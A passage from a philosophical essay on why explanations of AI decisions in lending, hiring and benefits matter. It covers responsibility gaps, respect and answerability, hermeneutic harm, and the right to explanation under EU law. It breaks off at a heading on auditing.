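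The officer also has little to tell the baker, who may take little comfort in the model's general reliability. Whether enough accuracy could make up for these losses is a separate question. But the losses are real, and we can describe them without claiming that the officer has stopped being an agent.

### Grounds that nobody weighs

In step 5, the operator receives the grounds and decides whether they are good. Brand and Nannini themselves doubt that this happens reliably. They cite studies in which explanations did not necessarily improve users' understanding or ability to use AI. They also suspect that the usual experiments, with paid participants in simplified settings, miss much of what matters in a workplace. A hierarchy may discourage staff from asking questions, and managers may reward speed over careful evaluation. They therefore want researchers to study organisations from the inside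 over long periods.

The usual output of these tools, a list of weighted features, also may not be reasons at all. Even a tool that produces excellent reasons can fail to make anyone reason, as a case from Nevada suggests. In AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the legal scholar Pasquale discusses officials there, called referees, who could use generative AI to write the justifications for their decisions on unemployment benefits. He asks whether it is legal and moral to make justification so easy, and treats thinking as a duty that referees may not delegate. Ng, whose book he was discussing, replied in AUSPUBLAW's *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025). She quotes the promise that AI can cut the time for a decision "from three hours to five minutes", and objects that producing a written justification is not the same as doing the intellectual work.

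A referee who signs such a text after five minutes, without weighing the grounds it gives, is as much an instrument as the officer with a bare score, even though she can cite much more than the AI's say-so. This is also harder to notice, because a claimant who receives three fluent paragraphs will probably assume that somebody thought about his case. If he were told only that "the AI said so", he would know that nobody had.

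Brand and Nannini can say that an explanation nobody weighs has no value, since they value an explanation only as far as it helps the operator. The Nevada case suggests that such an explanation can also do harm, by making an unconsidered decision look considered.

### From responsibility to reasons

Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without relying on role reversal. Brand links the two approaches in a short note, arguing that explanations help make people responsible for what they do by letting them justify it.

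Baum and colleagues use an example from hiring. Herbert is a human resources manager, and April, a Black woman, has applied for a management job. Suppose a fully automated system rejects her because of her race and gender. April has suffered discrimination, but there may be no one she can rightly blame for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

They give two reasons for closing it. First, people who know they may be blamed have an incentive to decide carefully. Second, the victim of a natural disaster has nobody to be angry with, but people built, sold and installed the system that harmed April, so it seems unjust to April if none of them has to answer for the harm.

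Baum and colleagues think attempts to blame the developers, or whoever bought the system, will often fail. Many people contributed, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this particular output, since even a well-tested system can go wrong when an applicant has an unusual combination of features. The company may have bought the least biased system anyone could build, in which case it is hard to say what it did wrong. They conclude that a person should usually make the final decision, with the system only recommending. They allow exceptions where there is no time to hand over control, as in some self-driving cars, or where little is at stake, as with film recommendations.

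In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) gives another reason to keep a person involved. When a decision concerns someone's life or liberty, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, respect for that person's dignity requires a moral agent who owns the decision. This is partly because someone must be accountable, but more fundamentally, Susienka thinks, because the person deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake in their particular life. No progress on explainability would make it acceptable to leave such decisions to a machine, and an explanation of the machine's output would not be enough to make the human appreciate the stakes.

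Baum and colleagues argue that putting Herbert in charge is not enough either, because responsibility has what philosophers call an epistemic condition. A person is morally responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing under the relevant descriptions. If someone flips a light switch and, by a freak accident, electrocutes her neighbour, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution.

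Herbert may be in a similar position. He knows that he is rejecting April, but if a trustworthy body has accredited the system and he has no reason to suspect bias, he can't know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for that. An explanation can change this, even if race is not among the system's inputs. It may show Herbert that the decisive factors were April's college, hobbies and postcode, and he may then recognise a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood. He still can't be certain, but he has grounds for suspicion and can check how the system rated candidates with similar profiles.

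The explanation opens Herbert to blame, which may seem a strange benefit, but it also gives him the chance to avoid doing wrong. Babushkina thinks that discussions of AI have paid too much attention to who is to blame after a harm and too little to preventing it. The person adopting the animal should ask how to avoid bringing home a wolf, not whether it would be her fault if she did. April would presumably also rather be considered fairly for the job than have someone to resent.

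### When Herbert and the system disagree

Baum and colleagues next consider the case where Herbert puts April in his top three but the system leaves her out without explanation. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and work experience abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons for ranking her so highly.

Since Herbert can't tell whether the system is biased or has correctly detected that people like April soon leave, he doesn't know which choice would get him the best candidate. He would have the same problem if he secretly wanted to damage the company by appointing somebody unsuitable. Baum and colleagues infer that he cannot guide his decision by his goals, whatever they are, and so is not directly responsible for its outcome.

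They don't think we can dismiss such cases as rare. If the system is useful only when it agrees with Herbert, they argue, it is pointless, since he would have made the same choice anyway. If it disagrees and he has no explanation, it undermines the responsibility he was there to bear.

This dilemma seems oversimplified. Agreement from an independent source can reasonably make Herbert more confident, which is useful if he has to decide whether to spend another week interviewing. Unexplained disagreement can also be useful if it prompts him to reread a file he read too quickly. And if he follows the system knowing that such systems can have hidden biases, one might hold him responsible for taking that risk, though this is a lesser charge than discrimination. But if the disagreement remains after he rereads the file, Baum and colleagues are right that he has little basis for resolving it.

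They think a reason explanation would help him most. It sets out the information the system relied on and the role each piece played, so he can find out what kind of disagreement he is having. In a disagreement of fact, he and the system have different information. He may believe April has more experience than the others when she has less, and he can check this. In a disagreement of relation, he and the system have the same information but give it different weight. Experience abroad might count heavily for Herbert and hardly at all in the system.

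Some facts matter because of their effect on other reasons. In the paper's most elaborate example, both Herbert and the system have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. In the system, the bribe cancels her Yale education as a reason to hire her and also counts against her as evidence of poor moral integrity. Herbert, who has low moral character in this version, agrees that the Yale degree no longer counts. But he takes the bribe as a reason to hire her, since a rich and well-connected family could be useful to the company.

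A counterfactual explanation would help him less. He would learn that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not paid the bribe, but not whether the bribe had cancelled a reason in her favour, counted against her, or both. He needs to know this because he accepts the first and rejects the second.

According to Baum and colleagues, once Herbert has the reasons, he can weigh them all and resolve the disagreement in a non-arbitrary way. But Kozlovski, writing about human control of AI, argues that weighing reasons may not single out one rationally preferable option. Herbert might understand exactly why the system ranked another candidate above April and still find that her experience and the risk of her leaving do not settle which candidate to choose. His choice would then be arbitrary in one sense, but he would know what he was choosing between, which is what the epistemic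 condition requires. The argument about responsibility can therefore hold even if Baum and colleagues are too optimistic about resolving disagreements.

### What each argument can show

Baum and colleagues' argument needs neither a theory of reciprocal duties nor the claim that an operator without an explanation acts as a mere instrument. They are also much more specific about what an explanation should contain. It should give the considerations that mattered most, which way and how strongly each one counted, and whether any cancelled or weakened another. Which considerations are relevant may depend on what Herbert already knows and what he is trying to do, so they suggest that the tool begin with a few and let him ask for more. This gives them a reason to prefer interactive explanations, and Brand and Nannini's six steps contain nothing comparable.

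However, people can be responsible for a decision and still behave badly. The Herbert who admires bribery can know exactly what he is doing when he hires April for her mother's money, and be fully responsible for it. Brand and Nannini expect an operator's reasons to be ones that both the operator and the people affected by the decision could accept if they changed places. Herbert would have trouble justifying his reason to the candidates whose mothers didn't bribe anyone.

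Brand and Nannini's argument also applies to decisions that nobody has cause to complain about. If a loan officer approves whatever the model recommends and every borrower repays, there may be no harm for anyone to answer for. On their view, something has still gone wrong, because she made none of the decisions for reasons of her own. People who think a doctor is entitled to trust her laboratory may not be convinced, especially if the officer knows the model is reliable.

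The two arguments differ most clearly when an operator ignores the explanation. The epistemic condition requires only that she be in a position to know what she is doing. If the screen shows that the baker's postcode drove his score and she clicks past it, she may well be responsible for the discrimination, which would close the responsibility gap. For Brand and Nannini, the tool has achieved nothing. A bank that mainly wanted somebody to blame could therefore install explanations and not care whether its officers read them. But if it also gave them only two minutes for each file, they probably would not be in a position to know much about what they were doing.

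## Arguments that being given an explanation matters for its own sake

Brand and Nannini, like Baum and colleagues, start from the person who makes the decision. The applicant benefits too, but mainly because an officer who knows the grounds for a score is likely to decide more carefully. Other philosophers think the applicant has her own claim to an explanation, regardless of what she could do with it.

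Most people who are refused a loan could use an explanation, which makes it hard to test whether being given one also matters for its own sake. A hypothetical case in which the explanation has no use avoids this problem. Marta, a retired teacher, applies for a cheap loan to insulate her old house under a one-off scheme. An opaque model scores her application, and the bank turns her down. The scheme closes that evening and allows no appeals. Marta has since decided to move in with her daughter and will never borrow again. The bank is about to scrap the model, so nobody will learn anything from her case. She still calls to ask why the bank refused her.

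The usual practical reasons for giving Marta an explanation no longer apply. She can't use it to contest the decision, do better next time or help anyone fix the system, which are the uses Robinson calls instrumental. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues, more subtly, that opacity undermines people's autonomy by hiding ways they could affect the outcome, but Marta can no longer affect it.

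Many people would still say the bank owes her an answer. They may only be carrying over a habit from cases where reasons are useful, so their view needs an argument to support it.

### Whether unexplainable systems are dehumanising

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, accepts that explanations can help secure fairness, trust, accountability and governance. He argues that they are also intrinsically valuable, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. He gives three versions of this argument, based on participation, knowledge and actualization, and considers each compelling on its own.

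His sources suggest the tradition he has in mind. He cites Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and eventually kill a man without ever telling him the charge, and the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which entitles a defendant to know the accusation. He also cites Aristotle and the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described oppression as an institutional barrier to people's self-development.

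One could argue from participation that people should have a part in decisions that shape their lives, and that Marta can hardly take part in one if nobody can tell her what it depends on. On this view, the bank should have let her take part in the decision instead of treating her only as an input to it. This argument is strong while a decision is still open, but Marta's is closed by the time she calls, so an explanation comes too late to let her take part.

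The replacement test doesn't help the argument either. Suppose the bank had invited applicants to help write the scheme's rules and had given each a hearing. Marta would have participated more than most borrowers do, without any explanation of her score. A defender could object that a hearing is a mere formality if she doesn't know which points to address. That seems right, but then the explanation matters as a means of participating well, not for its own sake.

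Knowledge suits Marta's case better, because she can still acquire it. Aristotle begins the *Metaphysics* by remarking that all human beings by nature desire to know. On this view, keeping Marta ignorant of the bank's reasons for treating her as it did slights something central to being human. But suppose a neighbour who works at the bank privately tells her those reasons. She then knows exactly what the bank could have told her. If only knowledge mattered, the bank's own explanation would have been one of several ways to get it.

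Some of what the bank could tell her is also probably not worth knowing for its own sake. Knowing that the age of her boiler added two points to her score may be worth no more than knowing the number of bricks in her house. The man in Kafka's novel wants to know the charge because it is a charge against him. Perhaps people want to know what others hold against them in particular, even when knowing it is no use to them.

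Actualization is the development of a person's capacities. Someone who lives among institutions that never give reasons gets little practice in weighing reasons, answering back and correcting herself, and may eventually stop trying. One refused loan late in life won't do this to Marta, so the argument is more convincing about a whole life or a whole society than about a single decision. Over a whole life, it also has a better chance of showing that explanations matter as more than a means to something else. If running your own life partly consists of understanding what happens to you and responding to it, then having reasons is part of running your life, not just training for it.

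All three versions rest on the claim that unexplainable systems can be dehumanising, and this claim alone doesn't show that explanations have more than instrumental value. Seat belts prevent terrible injuries, yet their value is purely instrumental. Whether explanations are different depends on what dehumanisation is. If it is a feeling, such as feeling like a number, then an explanation is a way to relieve that feeling, and a pill might work as well. If it is a way of treating people, then withholding reasons from someone may itself be part of treating her as less than a person. Colaner needs the second reading, and even then his conclusion covers only the systems that treat people in this way.

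### What the bank owes Marta before it decides

Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023) note in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that many scholars object to opaque systems in high-stakes decisions such as loans and parole, but have no widely accepted explanation of why transparent systems are morally better. Behrends and colleagues propose that decision-makers owe decision-subjects duties of consideration, which the use of automated systems sometimes violates. They regard such a violation as a weighty reason against using an opaque system, but do not claim that using one is always wrong.

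Some of these duties are epistemic, meaning they concern how the decision-maker handles evidence. *What we owe to decision-subjects* discusses them in terms of accuracy, ignoring available evidence, and using morally inadmissible evidence. Marta's bank might fail on accuracy if its model's predictions about pensioners were little better than chance. It might ignore available evidence if she had enclosed a letter saying that last year's late payments dated from a hospital stay, and nothing in the process took account of it. It would use inadmissible evidence if the model inferred her religion from her spending, however well religion predicted repayment. An officer who sees only the score can't tell whether the bank has done any of these things.

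Other duties are practical and concern what the decision-maker does with the evidence. Two lenders with the same evidence might agree that Marta has a 12 per cent chance of default but apply different decision rules. One refuses everybody above 10 per cent, while the other also considers how badly an applicant needs a warm house. Marta could reasonably complain that the first rule gives her interests no weight. Behrends and colleagues also argue for duties of "agential consideration", which go beyond having a good rule. Presumably they think Marta is owed something only an agent can give, so a rule that happens to produce the right answer about her may not be enough if nobody has thought about her.

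Behrends and colleagues say that their account can meet three major challenges to the moral importance of transparency, including the definition problem and the double standard problem. The definition problem is that people disagree about what makes a system transparent, and it is awkward to demand a property that has no agreed definition. An account based on duties can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring whatever information the officer would need to give Marta proper consideration.

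People are often poor at explaining themselves, which raises the double standard problem. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a version by Zerilli and colleagues, who suggest that we demand a high level of explanation from machines that humans sometimes fail to meet. But the same duty of consideration applies to human lenders. An officer who refuses Marta on a hunch, without opening her file, wrongs her too. An opaque model can, however, make it harder to find out whether the bank has met this duty.

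Defenders of transparency also have to address opaque models that are more accurate than people. On this account, the bank owes Marta accuracy, and she can complain if it neglects that, but it owes her other things too. It could still fail her by using a very accurate model that relies on her religion or leaves out her letter.

To run the replacement test, imagine two banks that send Marta the same letter of refusal. At one, an officer reads her file, checks what the model's score is based on and reluctantly turns her down. At the other, nobody reads the file and the score triggers the letter automatically. If the second bank wronged her even though its decision was correct and she never finds out, then considering a person's case has a value that doesn't depend on the results.

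However, neither bank has told Marta anything. An officer can consider an application fully without explaining the decision afterwards, and she can explain at length a decision that nobody considered, as the benefits referees in Nevada could have done with their generated texts. In this account, it is the officer who needs the explanation, as a means of doing her duty.

Marta might need to hear the explanation to be sure that somebody considered her case. That would be a real benefit, but the explanation would then be valuable as evidence, not for its own sake. If she could be sure in some other way, perhaps because she knew the officer well, this argument would give her no further claim to hear the reasons.

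### Being unable to make sense of a refusal

Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, examine how the lack of an explanation affects the person who wants one. They define hermeneutic harm as the emotional and psychological pain that comes from a prolonged inability to make sense of an event in one's life. It is a secondary harm because it arises from trying to deal with something that has already happened, as trauma does after a mugging. An AI system can cause hermeneutic harm without being biased, faulty or misused.

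Rebera and colleagues explain how this happens with a distinction from psychology. Global meaning is a person's general picture of how things go and how people ought to behave, while situational meaning is her understanding of a particular event. When the two clash, she can revise her view of the event to fit her expectations (assimilation) or revise her expectations to fit the event (accommodation). Marta owns her house outright, has a good pension, and expects banks to lend to people like her. She might conclude that someone mixed up her form with another, or that banks no longer want old customers. If she knows too little to settle on either explanation, she may keep thinking about it for months.

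When another agent causes the harm, people usually want to know the motive. Rebera and colleagues quote Babalwa Mhlauli's testimony to South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission about her father's murder under apartheid: "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive." A refused loan is far less serious, and Rebera and colleagues accept that many hermeneutic harms are minor.

In their own example, a bank turns down a small business owner's strong application. She asks why and receives an "AI Decision Report", a huge data file that she doesn't know how to open. The bank's IT staff then take her through some of the model's weightings and thresholds, but they can't say precisely how particular parts of her application affected the result, so she goes home still not knowing why she was turned down.

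In a different version of the story, the bank manager invites the owner in. The manager explains the refusal clearly and honestly, referring to the details of her application, answers her objections firmly but respectfully, and discusses other ways to borrow. The owner still has no loan, and she may still disagree with the bank's criteria or even think them unfair, but she can now make sense of what happened.

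Explanation tools could plausibly have helped the owner who received the data file. Rebera and colleagues mention counterfactual explanations and contrastive ones, which tell someone why one thing happened instead of another. But they think such tools can prevent only part of the harm, because the explanations are only approximate and a bad one can make things worse by showing someone how little of the decision she can understand.

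Even a clear explanation may not be enough, because people also have expectations about how others ought to treat them. Rebera and colleagues describe the manager's explanation as "a mark of respect", and they count her manner and even the photographs on her desk as part of it. AI systems lack the social intelligence to meet all these expectations, and one that learned to imitate the manager perfectly would probably not be sincere.

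Sometimes a person objects to being subject to the decision at all. In another of their examples, a self-driving car calculates that braking for a pedestrian would cause a pile-up, and hits the pedestrian because that is the safest option overall. The pedestrian might understand this calculation completely and still object to a machine making it, and a better explanation tool would not resolve that objection.

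Hermeneutic harm is a good reason to explain things to people, and it could apply to Marta, who has no practical use for the reasons but may be distressed without them. But it is an instrumental reason, because it depends on explanations sometimes preventing pain. Rebera and colleagues say that other things can prevent it too. Putting an event down to bad luck, for example, may be enough to let someone move on. They also say that whether an account is true is secondary for making sense of an event, provided the account is coherent and fits the person's other beliefs.

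The idea of hermeneutic harm can't by itself explain what is wrong with a successful deception. Suppose the officer doesn't know why the model refused Marta, and tells her that the scheme had run out of money. Marta says she understands, and sleeps well. She suffers no hermeneutic harm, and since the scheme has closed, she will probably never discover the lie. If the officer nevertheless wronged her, a truthful explanation matters for more than peace of mind. Rebera and colleagues themselves warn that too much emphasis on making explanations psychologically satisfying could help people deceive and manipulate others.

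### Answering a person who asks

Lying to Marta is wrong in itself, so a critic could say that the case proves only that people shouldn't lie. Suppose instead that the officer politely tells her that the bank doesn't discuss its decisions. Marta accepts this and forgets about it by the weekend. This version of the case involves no lie or distress.

The officer's refusal to explain may still be wrong. Robinson, following the philosopher Seth Lazar, suggests that refusing to explain a decision to someone it affects can amount to denying that she is one's moral equal. His example is a worker who won't tell a colleague why he borrowed her mug. She presumably has her mug back and could do nothing useful with the reason, but by refusing to give one, he implies that he doesn't have to answer to her. The officer implies the same about Marta, in a more important matter.

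Robinson adds that an explanation can show that someone acted for the right kind of reasons. He cites John Stuart Mill's case of a man who saves someone from drowning in the hope of a reward. The rescue is the right act, but the motive makes it less praiseworthy. If Marta learned that the bank had refused her for a sexist reason, she would have grounds for resentment even if there were also a good reason to refuse her. In these cases, though, the motive seems to be what matters for its own sake, and the explanation is how other people learn about it.

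Answerability does better under the replacement test. When the neighbour tells Marta everything over the fence, she understands the refusal as well as she ever could, but the bank still hasn't answered her. If a bank officer instead gives her a careful, good-faith explanation that is false, the bank has tried to answer Marta, but she doesn't understand what happened. If Marta really loses something in each case, respect and understanding are separate goods, and a truthful answer from the bank would have given her both.

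The value of answering seems to depend on someone wanting an answer, or at least being entitled to ask for one. If Marta had thrown the letter away without a thought, it would be odd to say that the bank slighted her by not calling to explain. Some people would rather not hear why a stranger considers them a bad risk. This would make the value of answering conditional, like the value of Korsgaard's frying pans, but not instrumental. It would also mean that a bank can't make the world better simply by sending out more explanations.

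A bank may also be unable to respect anyone. Robinson thinks the kind of respect at stake requires certain mental states, such as recognising someone as an equal and acting from that recognition. Organisations don't have mental states, though individual people within them may be able to give explanations that express this respect. Robinson's requirement seems too strict, because courts give written reasons for their judgments, and a losing party can take these as a sign of her standing without knowing what the judge felt about her.

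Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, offers a less psychological idea, relational equality, which he describes as an aspiration to live in a society where people recognise one another as moral equals and where institutions reflect and support that equality. An institution that must answer the people it decides about might support that equality whatever its staff feel.

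Lazar's main argument, however, does not show that the bank owes Marta herself an explanation. He holds that when some people govern others, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether they are being governed legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful therefore owe it to the political community as a whole to be able to explain their decisions. Lazar contrasts this argument with Kate Vredenburgh's case for an individual right to explanation. The duty he describes would still hold after Marta's scheme closed, because it never depended on her chance of an appeal. But the bank could fulfil it by explaining its lending to the public in general terms, without returning her call. A small insulation scheme might not even count as governing anyone.

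Legal philosophy offers an argument closer to Marta's claim. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites Meyerson and Mackenzie, who argue that procedural justice requires giving defendants a chance to be heard "even if this is not necessary to reach the right result". He sees a similar concern in several arguments for explainable AI, which hold that people's ability to steer what happens to them matters even if the outcomes would have been the same without it. Marta can't steer anything now, but if being heard can matter when it doesn't change the verdict, it is less strange that being answered should matter too.

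### Whether the tool shares in the value

A critic can accept everything so far and still deny that explanation tools have any value beyond their effects. The critic can say that respect, understanding or consideration mattered in Marta's case, and that the software only helps to bring these about. Robbins doubts that the explanations these tools produce have ethical value, and Alpsancar and colleagues deny that explainability is a value in itself. Both could still say that the bank should have treated Marta better.

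A defender can resist this reply, at least for the act of explaining. Relief is a further effect of an answer, and Marta might have got it some other way. But when she asks why the bank refused her and the officer truthfully tells her, telling her is itself the respectful treatment, or a large part of it. To show that the answer was only a means, the critic would have to describe how the officer could show her the same respect without answering. Charm or a gift would not be enough, because her question would still be unanswered.

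By giving Marta a reason, the officer gives her something to assess, and so treats her as someone capable of judging whether the bank behaved well. The critic might say that giving reasons is only a convention for expressing respect, like bowing, and that another society could use a different one. This is partly true, since customs differ about who has to explain what to whom. But a bow would give Marta nothing to assess, and it is hard to see what other custom could treat her as capable of judging the bank without amounting to giving reasons. So the value of the officer's answer looks constitutive, and the purely instrumental view is wrong about at least some explanations.

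The defence doesn't extend easily to the explanation tool. If the officer had made the decision herself, or used a readable model, she could have answered Marta without the tool. Buijsman concludes that people must be able to explain the final decision, and that they can do this even when an opaque system has supported the person making it. He recommends keeping AI out of roles where its output largely replaces the decision and a human merely checks it. A bank that followed this advice could give Marta everything she was owed without using an explanation tool.

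Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the moral reasons for wanting explanations often seem to call for ones that are difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. If the bank owes Marta a reason it is prepared to defend, a list of weighted inputs may not be one. The argument from respect might then be a better reason to keep opaque models out of some decisions than to add explanation tools to those models.

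A tool still matters when the bank has let an opaque score decide the refusal, because the officer can't truthfully tell Marta why she failed without something that shows what the score was based on. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whose view Rebera and colleagues find plausible, suggests that explainable AI will succeed only if it makes systems intelligible to people, who then do the explaining. This gives the tool an important role in helping staff explain decisions, but the bank still needs people to talk to applicants, and it probably bought the model partly so that fewer staff would have to do this.

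A defender might go slightly further and argue that the tool's output could share in the constitutive value of the officer's answer. If she reads out the sentence "late payments raised your score most", those words become part of her answer, whoever or whatever composed them. But they can share in its value only if they are true of the model. An officer who is honestly mistaken has at least tried to answer Marta, but the bank is only pretending to answer if it knows that its tool is often wrong and has her read out the sentence anyway.

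The bank could also let a chatbot take Marta's call. Rebera and colleagues observe that a good manager conveys something about herself and also shows that the bank cares enough about its customers to employ people like her. A bank might convey a little of this with a chatbot if it had worked to make the answers truthful and let callers ask for a person. Another bank might install the same chatbot to stop people like Marta from reaching anyone, and it would not be trying to answer her even if she heard the same words.

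## Whether accuracy, justification or audits could do the same work

Unlike Marta, most people who ask for an explanation can still use one. The bakery's owner wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and what he would have to change to get a loan next year. But if those are his only reasons for wanting an explanation, something else might serve him better. The bank could use a more accurate model, defend its refusal without describing how the model works, or let outsiders audit its lending.

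### Explanation as a protection

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to protect themselves against powerful institutions, and that other kinds of information would not be enough. She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. To count as a right, such a limit must protect an important, widespread interest that is under threat. It must also protect that interest better than the alternatives would, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject.

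Vredenburgh has in mind an interest in informed self-advocacy, which combines several abilities. The baker can represent his interests, for instance by telling the bank that its rule about rental history is unfair to people who lived with their parents. He can adapt to the rules by building the record the bank wants. And he can hold the bank to account by getting it to correct an error. He can't do much of this if nobody will tell him the rules. Vredenburgh limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as those that control access to credit.

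She gives the example of Washington, D.C., which introduced a model called IMPACT in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers and used its results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation". A teacher who doesn't know what raises her score can't improve it or tell whether it is wrong.

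Most explanation tools don't produce the kind of explanation Vredenburgh wants. To contest a decision, she thinks, people need to know the relevant rule and the main reasons for having it. To plan ahead, they need to know what generally leads to the outcome the rule is meant to select for, such as what helps borrowers repay. Neither requires knowing how the model produced a particular score. A chart showing that the baker's rental record added nine points wouldn't explain why the bank cares about rent or how he could become a safer borrower.

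She considers the objection that evidence of wrongdoing would be enough. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several service jobs he was qualified for. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, then filed a discrimination complaint with the federal agency responsible for equal employment, even though nobody had explained the rejections.

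Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. An applicant might learn that she lost a job because of her credit score, but not that the employer treats credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this sign is doubtful. She can't object to the employer's reasoning until she knows what it is. This is a good point about applicants, but it may not show that they need explanations more than they need lawyers, since Behm's father got a long way with a tip from a friend.

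The right must also be affordable, and writing a different explanation for every customer would be very expensive for a bank. But a simple explanation may be too crude to help the baker, and he may not understand a detailed one. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and that people have free access to experts who can help them use this information.

General information about a system is sometimes enough for people to correct its mistakes. An Australian welfare algorithm checked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to many seasonal workers, who had earned nothing in some fortnights and a lot in others. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could correct their notices without learning how the system had handled their particular cases. In Indiana, by contrast, people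 whose benefit applications had failed received notices that gave only "failure to cooperate" as the reason. A caseworker could once have told them which signature was missing, but the state had automated the process and they had nobody to call.

Vredenburgh accepts that some models will be hard to describe even in general terms. When the stakes are high and an institution is imposing harms or distributing things people are entitled to, she would prohibit an opaque procedure if it prevents them from learning how to meet its rules. In an interview with Stanford, she said that a right lets someone object even to a system that is better overall.

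### Whether people have such a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that the state owes citizens justifications they can all accept), and a right to a general explanation of an entire automated system. In their view, each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it.

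The baker could run into all these problems. If the rental record belongs to someone else with the same name, he only needs to see the record. If the score comes from a large neural network, there may be no accurate explanation he could follow. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) describes a persistent gap between what a meaningful legal right would require and what machine learning systems can deliver. And if the model is unfair to everyone in his neighbourhood, a statistical study of the bank's lending is more likely to reveal it than anything he could learn from his own refusal.

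Karlan and Kugelberg also think defenders of the right single out some automated decisions without good reason, since governments rely on complicated science in many other areas of policy where people don't demand the same justification. This objection has less force against Vredenburgh, who applies her argument to human bureaucracies too. She could add that central banks publish their reasons for raising interest rates, even if few borrowers could follow their forecasting models.

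They concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. I expect a supporter of the right would question whether rarity matters so much. Few defendants are innocent and can be saved only by an appeal, yet every defendant can have a good reason to want the right to appeal. A refused applicant also can't know whether hers is one of the rare cases until someone explains the decision to her.

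Cordasco and Véliz object that self-advocacy requires true explanations that people can check, and that these demands can conflict with accuracy. They conflict when a decision-maker has to discover the right criteria instead of applying ones set in advance. An experienced lender may be good at spotting promising businesses partly because she notices things she couldn't have listed beforehand. If her bank allowed her to use only criteria that applicants could verify, she would probably make worse choices. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right by itself, though legality, fairness or trust may sometimes require a full explanation.

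European law gives people explanations largely so that they can contest decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, doubted that this amounted to a right to explanation, while Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, thought it did. The EU's Court of Justice sided with the second view in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a case about a customer whom a phone company had turned away after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, partly to challenge the result, and that a bare formula would not be enough. Article 86 of the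 EU's AI Act adds a right to learn what role a high-risk system, such as a credit model, played in a harmful decision, and the main elements of that decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, so in December 2026 the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

A legal right still leaves the refused applicant with most of the work. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which people get only the illusion of a remedy. They want more attention paid to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf. Vredenburgh's free experts would do some of this. She suggests they could collect complaints from many applicants and look for patterns, which is close to an audit.

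### Relying on a proven record

Some philosophers think that a model used for important decisions needs to be reliable but doesn't need to be explainable. Buijsman disagrees with this view and discusses three versions of it.

Alex London (2019) points out that doctors have often used treatments that worked before anyone understood why. He argues that where causal knowledge is lacking, insisting on an explainable model can harm patients "whose diseases go undiagnosed". Suppose that out of 1,000 patients with a cancer, a readable model detects it in 880 and an opaque one in 920. A hospital that chose the readable model would miss forty more cancers, and those patients would probably not feel that a clear explanation made up for the missed diagnosis.

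Babic and colleagues note that people have relied on paracetamol for decades, although scientists still don't fully know how it relieves pain. Following London, they attribute trust in medicines to clinical trials and the institutions that supervise them.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the view that researchers are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. For the process to count as reliable, the system must do well in tests, people must have specified, coded, used and maintained it properly, and its results must make sense in the light of expert knowledge. A system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well in tests, but it would fail the last requirement because facial structure is not a reliable indicator of criminality.

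Experts can easily apply their knowledge to that system because its only input is a face. The bakery's credit model has many inputs, each of which may be sensible by itself. To judge whether the model combines them sensibly, an expert would need to know something about how it works. So Durán and Jongsma's version of reliability may require a limited kind of explanation, though the expert would need it during testing and the loan officer might never see it.

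Maya Krishnan (2020) considers several reasons for wanting interpretable models and thinks other methods can address each one. According to Pedeferri's summary in *Against Interpretability* (2021), Krishnan argues that interpretability is a means to goals such as ethical and trustworthy AI, and that people should concentrate on those goals. She also denies that a causal account of a network would necessarily justify its output. Such an account might be like a person explaining their answer by listing which of their neurons had fired.

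Krishnan proposes reliability as an alternative to explanation for justifying belief in an output. When people want to combine the output with their own judgement, she thinks it is enough to know which features the model considered. The loan officer who wondered whether the score already took account of the baker's low debt would then learn that debt was an input, but not how much it had counted, so she still couldn't tell how far to adjust the score. Buijsman doubts Krishnan's solution because people in experiments have made little use of feature attributions, which contain more information than a list of inputs.

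### Auditing for discrimination

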